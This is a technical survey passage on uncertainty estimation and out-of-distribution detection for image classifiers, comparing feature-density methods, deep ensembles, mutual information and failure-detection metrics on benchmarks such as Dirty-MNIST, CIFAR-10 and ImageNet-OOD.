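Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. A deep ensemble clearly beat a single ordinary network at detecting textures and species photographs as novel, as did several methods that output sets of probability distributions. The single network was highly competitive at predicting which familiar images it would misclassify. Because the comparison is with an ordinary network, it doesn't show how well SNGP performs, but it does show that keeping several models is still worthwhile. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGPs when enough computing power is available.

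### Whether the variable matters

Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that whether a detector should flag the input (1, 1000) depends on what x₂ represents. If both variables are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a value a thousand standard deviations from normal. But if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network should ignore it.

The training labels can't settle the question. Compare two rules:

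- the label is the sign of x₁
- the label is the sign of x₁, but reversed whenever x₂ is above 100

A training set drawn from the Gaussian will never contain an x₂ above 100, so both rules fit it equally well, but they give different answers at (1, 1000). A network that has discarded x₂ can't express the second rule, so an ensemble of such networks would agree on the first and show no uncertainty. Two goals for an agent could also fit the training data equally well and differ elsewhere, if x₂ were the position of the object the agent is supposed to reach. An agent with no representation of that object couldn't pursue the right goal or notice the difference.

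SNGP would flag the input if its features kept enough information about x₂, but it would do so whether or not x₂ mattered, as the Mahalanobis detector did in the colour tint example. With a thousand irrelevant variables, it could flag an input whenever any of them took an unusual value.

People can sometimes supply knowledge about which differences matter when the labels lack it. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that moving an object doesn't change what it is. Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its inputs, which teaches it to ignore changes that the designers of the alterations consider harmless. AugMix, a popular version for images, raised the AUROC of the Gaussian process layer on CIFAR-10 from 0.964 to 0.978 without spectral normalization, and to 0.976 with it. For x₂, the alternative is to request the label of an input where x₂ is above 100. To do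 this, a system must still have x₂ among its features and have a reason to request that label.

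## Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing: feature density against deep ensembles

For a digit classifier, a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of a boot creates epistemic uncertainty. Many uncertainty scores can be high for both pictures, so a high score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built a dataset that makes this easy to see. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make an ambiguous digit, they took two real ones, compressed each into a short list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, blended the lists and turned the blend back into an image. They then drew several labels for the image from the probabilities given by an ensemble of digit classifiers, so the same picture could be labelled both 4 and 9. Their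 dataset, Dirty-MNIST, has 60,000 ordinary training digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The unfamiliar inputs come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls this combination the main community standard for testing a Bayesian network's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

### Two scores from one network

A classifier turns its logits into class probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

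H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability, 1 bit if two classes split it evenly, and about 3.3 bits if all ten digits are equally likely.

In networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, softmax entropy was low for ordinary digits and high for the most ambiguous ones, as it should be. For clothing it ranged from low to high, and it often matched the values for ambiguous digits. With a suitable network, the feature densities of clothing and digits did not overlap. However, ordinary and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, because the training set contained plenty of both.

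The table gives the AUROC for telling clothing from digits.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Feature collapse probably explains the poor densities of LeNet and VGG-16, since neither has residual connections, although the three networks also differ in other ways. The 0.999 comes from an easy test, since boots look nothing like digits. Another density method, from *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022), flagged every clothing picture in a similar test.

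### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

Suppose that a deep ensemble has M networks. If network m gives an input the class probabilities p_m, the ensemble predicts their average, p̄. The entropy of this average has two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(p_m) + I

The left side is the predictive entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and people usually read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, or how many bits about the label one would gain, on average, by learning which network was chosen. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities, so it measures disagreement.

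Two networks and two classes are enough to see how the parts behave.

| Input | Network outputs | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disputed | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Novel, with the same answer | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The ambiguous and disputed inputs have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so predictive entropy can't distinguish them, but mutual information can. For the novel input, all three scores are zero, as they would be for an ordinary digit. No other function of the outputs could distinguish the novel input from the ordinary digit, since the outputs are the same.

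A density score can react to the novel input because it uses the features. Suppose the networks share a single feature with variance 1 in each class, and the class means are 2 and −2. Under this model, a novel input with a feature of 12 belongs to the first class with odds of e⁴⁸ to 1, but its density is only e⁻⁵⁰ times the density at the class mean, or about 2 × 10⁻²². An ambiguous input at 0 still has 0.27 times the density at the mean, so a sensible threshold accepts it. The alarm about the novel input is right if the input is a boot, which is not a digit, but a waste of time if it is the Soviet tank in the desert.

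Mukhoti and colleagues demonstrated the split with five networks on a one-dimensional problem. Training inputs near −4 and near 4 could have either label, and there were no training inputs between −2 and 2. Predictive entropy was high in the ambiguous regions and in the gap, but mutual information was high only in the gap, where some networks were very confident and others were not.

If an ambiguous input and a disputed one have the same predictive entropy but the disputed one has more mutual information, its expected entropy must be lower. At least one network in the ensemble is therefore more certain about the disputed input than about the ambiguous one. Anyone who trains a single network might end up with that network, which explains why softmax entropy was so erratic on clothing. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, the distribution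 of softmax entropy varied considerably from network to network.

Dirty-MNIST makes the split look slightly cleaner than it would be on ordinary data. To remove junk images, the researchers filtered the ambiguous digits by an ensemble's mutual information. They then discarded those networks and trained new ones, but similar networks still tend to agree on the ambiguous digits that remain.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

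An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much to train and run as one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) needs a single network, and uses feature density for novelty and softmax entropy for ambiguity:

1. Train an ordinary classifier that has residual connections, with spectral normalization.
2. Run the training images through it and record the features z of each one.
3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its features, and its share π_c of the training set.
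4. Define the density of any feature vector as q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), a weighted sum of one Gaussian per class.
5. Choose a density threshold from the training images, such as the value that 99% of them exceed.
6. If a new input's density is below the threshold, report it as OOD and ignore the prediction.
7. Otherwise, compute the softmax entropy. Report the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high, and output the predicted class if it is low.

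The density resembles the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, except that each class has its own covariance matrix and the training method is designed to prevent feature collapse. The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that one model can't generally give the best estimates of both density and class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussians classified almost as accurately as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but their average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger (4.1 percentage points against 2.2).

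Separating the two scores helps most when a system selects which images people should label. One experiment started with 20 labelled digits and added labels from a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Selecting the images with the highest softmax entropy never raised accuracy much above 50%, because ambiguous images kept using up the labels. DDU reached 70% with 240 labels. An ensemble also did well with selection by mutual information, but worse with predictive entropy.

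The main results for photographs come from a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a standard setup in 2021. The last three columns give the AUROC for detecting each unfamiliar dataset. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs from 200 classes.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
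| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 96.6% | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a fraction of the compute, a strong result for such a simple method. Predictive entropy beat mutual information on two of the three datasets, even though entropy does not separate ambiguity from disagreement. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so there is little ambiguity to confuse with disagreement. Rankings also depend heavily on how each team trains its networks. Liu and colleagues found that SNGP beat an ensemble on house numbers.

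Residual connections again seem to matter more than spectral normalization. Without spectral normalization, the same network's feature density still scored 0.961 on house numbers, while VGG-16's density scored about 0.89 with or without it.

Mukhoti and colleagues treat low feature density as epistemic uncertainty, because adding an input to the training set should raise its density and lower the uncertainty about it. When they trained on all of CIFAR-10 instead of a tenth of it, feature density rose and an ensemble's average mutual information fell from 0.457 to 0.048. But density and epistemic uncertainty are different quantities, and one can be a poor guide to the other. The 100 km taxi ride has a low density, yet its price is nearly certain. In a network that sorts tanks by brightness, a US tank in sunshine can have ordinary features and a very low softmax entropy, so it passes both of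 DDU's tests even though the network wrongly labels it "Soviet".

### Agreement by accident

An ensemble might not catch the sunny US tank either. The enumeration algorithm checks the whole version space, but an ensemble checks only five or ten networks, which are far from a random sample of that space. They share an architecture, a training set and a training algorithm biased toward simple rules, so they may all learn the same rule.

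Suppose training produces a brightness rule 99% of the time and a tank-type rule 1% of the time. An ensemble of five networks then has a 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% chance of containing only brightness networks. In that case, all five label the sunny US tank "Soviet", so the mutual information is zero. An ensemble would need 299 networks to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the tank-type rule.

Even that would barely raise the mutual information, which is about 0.03 bits out of a possible 1 when one network in 299 disagrees with the rest. Mutual information weights each rule by how often training finds it. A version-space learner abstains if even one rule disagrees, however rarely training would find that rule.

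Different random starts don't guarantee different rules. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) note in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* that they usually lead to different weights, but that different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Features that correlate strongly with the labels may also shape training so much that other solutions become unreachable. Brightness would be such a feature in the tank photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues similarly suggest that the ensemble does poorly on the two moons because the data are simple, which leads all the networks to generalize in the same way. Steger and colleagues' method adds a training penalty that pushes the predictions apart on extra, unlabelled images.

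*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose that half of all trained networks output (1, 0) on some input and the other half output (0, 1). The disagreement between individual networks is 1 bit. If we average the networks in groups of 64 and treat each average as one model, nearly all the averages are close to (0.5, 0.5) and the disagreement between them is only about 0.01 bits, even though the networks within each group disagree as much as before.

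Kirsch grouped 24 ResNet-50 networks in this way and found that their disagreement on house numbers collapsed as the groups grew, while the AUROC slowly fell. Single networks may do some of this averaging internally. Among simple networks trained on MNIST, wider ones disagreed less at about the same accuracy, but their AUROC for clothing improved slightly, so the collapse affects the size of the score more than the ranking. A threshold chosen for a small network could still miss almost all novel inputs when applied to a large one.

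Kirsch also connects this to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, so that disagreement vanishes. That also requires the networks to start with the same outputs, for instance all zeros. Otherwise, as the formula behind random network distillation shows, even infinitely wide networks generally still differ away from the training data after training.

### How the scores compare now

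The 2021 results for DDU have held up on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs from the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published with their *probly* software in 2026. "Near" datasets contain classes similar to the familiar ones, and "far" datasets contain very different images.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
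| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| DUQ | – | – | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper, same ten networks | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

On near ImageNet classes, DDU did much worse than an ordinary network. The ensemble was more consistent, and the credal wrapper improved on it without further training. The wrapper records the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives each class. It then considers every prediction that stays within those ranges, and its score is the highest entropy among them minus the lowest. If nine networks output (1, 0) and one outputs (0, 1), the mutual information is 0.47 bits, but the wrapper's score is 1 bit. The wrapper treats a single disagreeing network much as a version space would,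 which may be why it does better. Its score is still zero if all ten networks happen to agree.

Ambiguity and disagreement have also proved hard to separate on ImageNet. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods, 12 of which allow the split. For all 12, the expected entropy and the mutual information had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so an input that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so less familiar, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most.

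The same study compared the methods on several tasks, using mildly corrupted ImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis detector did best and DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. Both methods fit Gaussians to features, so the gap between them is little evidence for or against feature density in general. The Mahalanobis detector was helped by training on corruptions of the same severity, and its lead disappeared when the severity went up by one level.

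The Mahalanobis detector was useless for predicting which familiar images the classifier would get wrong. Its scores were also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label. Mucsányi and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a score that responds only to novelty complements one that responds to ambiguity. The detector's scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary network.

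The table of two networks shows why the best score depends on the task. An ambiguous digit is familiar, so an OOD detector should accept it, and its mutual information is zero. But any label for it has a 50% chance of being wrong, so a system that abstains to avoid mistakes should reject it. Predictive entropy is the better score for that purpose.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, turn this into a general rule. Their experiments confirm that mutual information works best for OOD detection. For catching errors, they recommend a measure of total uncertainty based on the loss the system is meant to reduce. If all that matters is whether the label is correct, that measure is the probability that the averaged prediction is wrong.

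For example, one network might output (0.6, 0.4) and another (0.9, 0.1). They disagree slightly, with a mutual information of 0.09 bits, but both give the same label, so finding out which network is right would not change the label. The average output is (0.75, 0.25), so the decision whether to abstain should use a 25% chance of error.

Results on choosing which examples to label are less consistent. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, total uncertainty usually worked at least as well as disagreement. On one tabular dataset, an ensemble that chose by disagreement averaged 78.3% accuracy over the course of training, compared with 85.7% for total uncertainty and 87.5% for an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. Disagreement and density worked better in the Dirty-MNIST experiment, but 98% of its pool was ambiguous. In a pool with few ambiguous images, high predictive entropy more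 often marks an input near a class boundary, where another label can be useful.

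## ImageNet classifiers: harmless changes flagged and harmful ones missed

A classifier trained on photographs of dogs should still recognize a pencil sketch of a dog, which is OOD but has the same correct label. Researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x), does not. A new camera or another hospital's scanner usually causes covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane.

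A detector can therefore have two jobs, which *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls new-class detection and failure detection. A new-class detector should accept any sketch of a dog. The usual reason, given in *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on ensemble-based detection, is that the classifier ought to be able to label it. A failure detector should accept the sketch only if the classifier labels it correctly.

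| Input to a classifier of cats and dogs | New-class detector should | Failure detector should |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "dog" | accept | accept |
| Sketch of a dog, labelled "cat" | accept | flag |
| Ordinary photo of a dog, labelled "cat" | accept | flag |
| Airplane, labelled "cat" | flag | flag |

The two kinds of shift are not always easy to tell apart. Yang and his co-authors imagine a classifier with only two classes, dogs and vehicles. Because it may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, a cat could count as either a new class or an unfamiliar kind of animal. The lion posed the same problem for a classifier of house cats and dogs.

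### New classes without new styles

Most tests of new-class detection change the style of the images as well as their class. The familiar dataset is usually ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and the unfamiliar images often come from a different source, such as a collection of textures. A detector can therefore do well on these tests by reacting to style alone.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove this shortcut. They took new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, so that both sets of images came from the same collection process. They then excluded:

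- classes that contain an ImageNet-1K class or fall inside one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream
- all organisms, because their categories overlap inconsistently ("herbivore" includes pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy of labels doesn't connect the two)
- classes like the cat in the example of dogs and vehicles
- classes that people can't reliably tell from a familiar one, such as violas and violins

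The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a six-hour review. The finished dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The simplest uses only the classifier's highest class probability. ViM combines features with logits, and ASH-B alters the features before computing a score. The table gives AUROCs for detecting new classes. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different source.

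| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of familiar classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Highest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

ASH-B beats the simplest detector by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but does slightly worse than it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector gains as much as one point. Scores are worse in the last column, where the Mahalanobis detector's 0.307 means that it rates a sketch of a familiar class as more novel than a photograph of a new class about 69% of the time.

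Yang and colleagues tested whether distance from the training data could explain the detectors' reaction to sketches. They used ImageNet-R, a set of familiar classes in artistic and other unusual renditions, and sorted its images and those of ImageNet-OOD by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured distance using the features of a separate network trained without labels. At the same distance, ViM and two other recent detectors still reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes in ImageNet-OOD.

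Even zooming in on a photograph can make a novelty detector rate it as much less familiar. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and ViM ranked it as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. The network also labelled a zoomed-in version correctly, with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked that version as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

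Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned from any data, so no image should count as more familiar than another, and a detector should score about 0.5. But the Mahalanobis detector flagged blurry pictures as novel and rated noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Scores on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5. These scores therefore partly reflect the pixels and the architecture rather than anything learned in training.

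*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They sorted ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, using features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, and changed much less with covariate shift. However, the styles in ImageNet-21K are much like those in ImageNet-1K. When they generated images in styles such as papercut, style affected the Mahalanobis detector about as much as content did, with AUROC rising 2.9 points per level of covariate shift and 2.7 per level of semantic shift.

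The two studies also measure different things. Long and colleagues measure how easily a detector finds new classes in various styles, while the sketch test measures whether it can distinguish a new class from a familiar one in a new style. A detector can do well on the first measure and still flag every sketch as novel.

### Five kinds of shift

A deployed system may face changes other than new classes and new styles. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) presents BROAD, a benchmark built from twelve datasets that cover five kinds of shift: new classes, corruptions such as blur or snow, adversarial images (altered slightly to make a network fail), synthetic images from image generators, and photographs that show at least two ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer.

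| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
| Mixture of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

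The Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers is the best of these at finding corruptions and adversarial images. On photographs that contain objects from several classes, it does far worse than guessing because it rates them as more typical than ordinary images. This matters in cases like the one Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe, where a system that looks for dangerous objects is given a photograph of a knife next to a hat and reports only the hat.

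The researchers proposed the mixture in the last row themselves. It fits a density model to eight detectors' scores on familiar images, then flags images with unusual combinations of scores. It is rarely the best method on a particular shift, but it averages 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single detector.

A high score also doesn't show what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to flipped photographs, adversarial images, butterflies and handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. All four groups scored differently from the familiar images, but their scores overlapped heavily with one another. Someone who sees a high score therefore can't tell from it whether to retrain the classifier, add a class or do nothing.

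### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues looked for the causes of missed detections in four ImageNet classifiers. For each set of OOD images, they first trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the features of those images from the features of familiar ones, and then tested it on new images from both sets. The oracle has an advantage over a real detector, which has no OOD examples to learn from. If even the oracle fails, the features probably don't contain the difference.

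On the harder datasets, the oracle failed on some images. Li and colleagues call this part of the error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle is linear. For example, if a feature is near 0 for familiar images and equally often near −10 or 10 for OOD images, no linear score can separate the two groups, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. The oracle is still a good rough guide to what the features contain.

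A small experiment shows how the information gets lost. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, to 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely better than chance, as one would expect from feature collapse.

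Larger networks do better, but error falls slowly as size increases. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on images from the internet, still had over 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD. Some models did much better after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but that dataset includes the ImageNet-OOD classes, so they were no longer new to those models.

The other cause of error is that detectors use too many features. Li and colleagues computed principal components from familiar and OOD images together, then kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

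This improvement also depends on having the OOD images in advance. With one vision transformer, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and species photographs.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 other settings, including documents and text. A linear classifier given labelled OOD examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

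An initial mistake in that study shows how much a detector's measured performance depends on which inputs are labeled OOD. On one document benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because the test counted memos as OOD even though they were in the training data. The detector was therefore penalized for correctly scoring them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training set and retrained the models, the AUROC was 0.911.

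### Confident mistakes and the price of caution

Detectors that use the classifier's confidence have the same problems, because the confidence is computed from the same features. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many OOD images it accepted. Over 14 models and three OOD datasets, a detector based on the highest class probability accepted 66.5% on average. Detectors based on three other confidence scores accepted over 60%. For the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD, the figure fell from 83% with a ResNet-18 to 56% with the best model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

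Conversely, a score that measures doubt about the label flags familiar images along with new ones, as it did with the ambiguous digits. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers are often unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was about 0.6.

Not every accepted OOD input is a mistake, though. In a test on language, Li and colleagues used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, it accepted about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could label these examples correctly. If it does, it should accept them, but the test still counts each acceptance as an error.

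One popular remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about a set of outlier images. The loss is

E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α·E[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and u assigns every class the same probability. The weight α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, using small photographs of other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

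The extra training reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images of the familiar classes that came from other sources or had added blur and noise. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The training pushes the network towards giving every class equal odds over a wide range of inputs, and some harmless variants of familiar images fall in that range. Convolutional networks and data augmentation, by contrast, are meant to keep the label the same when an image changes harmlessly.

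### Does more data silence disagreement?

Li and colleagues also object in principle to using disagreement to detect OOD inputs. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, they argue, only one plausible model would remain, so there would be no disagreement about any input. OOD inputs would still exist, so disagreement can't be a test for them.

A network that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks illustrates the argument. Its features come from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and a Gaussian distribution over the final layer's weights represents the plausible models. As the training set grew, the Gaussian contracted and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

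The conclusion is right that disagreement doesn't measure where an input comes from, as D'Angelo and Henning showed with a class of just two functions. But more data leave a single model only if they vary enough to distinguish every wrong model from the right one. Suppose the taxi company records a million rides, none with any waiting. It then knows the rate per kilometre almost exactly, but the standard deviation for the ride with half an hour of waiting is still 5, because the new rides contain no information about waiting. Similarly, a million more photographs of sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy US tanks would not rule out the brightness rule.

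Sometimes the remaining models agree everywhere. If one of them is right, they all are, and there should be no alarm, as with the 100 km taxi ride if fares are linear. An alarm about that ride would help someone studying which rides customers take, but not someone deciding whether to trust the price.

Disagreement among plausible models can miss an error when the hypothesis class omits the true rule. Suppose the company caps its fares at 150. Every linear rule that fits the short rides still puts the long one at about 300, and data from more short rides would only make the rules' predictions agree more closely on the wrong fare. D'Angelo and Henning note that Bayesian uncertainty about a network's weights doesn't cover this kind of error.

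The usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty leave it out as well. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) explains that these definitions compare the fitted model with the one the same class would produce from unlimited data, and do not count any gap between that model and the truth. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) similarly interprets common measures as the expected loss from having too little data, assuming the model is correct.

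*DEUP* (2021) proposes measuring excess risk instead, a predictor's expected loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. With squared error, the excess risk for the capped ride is about 150² = 22,500, while the variance among linear rules is 0.2. Excess risk is the right quantity for deciding whether to trust the price, but it is much harder to obtain because the short rides contain no evidence of the cap.

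Models in an ensemble can also agree by accident, as when all of them are brightness networks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, all the plausible models share one set of features and differ only in the final layer, so the contraction of the Gaussian doesn't show that networks with other features would agree. The plot illustrating the effect also shows the highest class probability after averaging, which depends on both disagreement and ambiguity. The experiment is good evidence against this approximation but weaker evidence against using disagreement as a signal.

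### Scoring detectors by the errors they prevent

Many papers on OOD detection say they aim to stop classifiers from failing unnoticed, but then test something else. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises this using the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. Researchers could disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier, but they can easily check whether the classifier labelled it "ape".

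They therefore propose to judge a detector by the errors among the predictions it accepts. They sort the predictions from most to least confident, compute the error rate for the first prediction, then for the first two, and so on, and average these rates. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. If there are four predictions and only the third is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 0.146. A better detector would put the wrong prediction last, which lowers the average to 0.0625. A classifier that made no errors would score 0 with any detector, so preventing mistakes also improves the score.

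Jaeger and his co-authors compared detectors under many kinds of shift. The table gives AURCs for a vision transformer. For the rows on new classes, they removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, to focus on images from the new classes.

| Familiar data and shift | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unfamiliar subclasses | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| Camelyon, unfamiliar subclasses | 0.063 | 0.095 |
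| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.208 | 0.185 |

The Mahalanobis detector outperforms the classifier's own confidence when the classes are new but does worse when they are not. Across the study, no published method consistently beat the highest class probability. Standard 32-bit arithmetic had put that score at an unfair disadvantage by rounding many probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, 64-bit arithmetic raised the score's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

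Jaeger and colleagues also tested disagreement. They made 50 variants of each network by randomly switching off units, and measured disagreement as the mutual information among them. This was no better overall than plain confidence, even under shift. However, variants of one trained network are a narrow sample of the plausible models, so the result is weak evidence of how well disagreement among more varied models could work.

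Yang and colleagues found why a detector's rank can depend on the task. On ImageNet-OOD, the highest logit was better than the highest class probability at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 against 0.869). The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The highest logit's advantage came from rating misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar. This improves new-class detection, because those photographs show familiar classes, but it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

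In contrast, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that detectors ranked similarly whether the task was to find adversarial and corrupted images or only the errors those images caused. But they used corruptions at maximum strength, and one of their attacks reduced the transformer's accuracy from 85.3% to 0.4%. The two tasks are almost the same when nearly every altered image causes an error, but they differ when the shifts are mild.

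A monitor can apply the same idea to a stream of inputs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) recommends raising an alarm only when a chosen measure of loss, such as the error rate, has risen significantly. Its tests run continuously while controlling the rate of false alarms. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the monitor raises an alarm if the error rate rises from 4% to 9%, but not if the images look different and the error rate stays the same. However, someone must supply correct labels after deployment, and the alarm doesn't identify which patients were affected. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduces Detectron, which looks for harmful shifts without new labels.

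### Inputs with no correct label

Counting errors works less well when none of the available labels is correct. If the classifier of apes and bears receives a meerkat, any answer it gives is wrong. This counts as an error, but a set of labelled apes and bears contains no examples of this kind of failure. Disagreement among models may not reveal it either, because they can all choose the same wrong label, just as classifiers of cats and dogs can all agree about an airplane.

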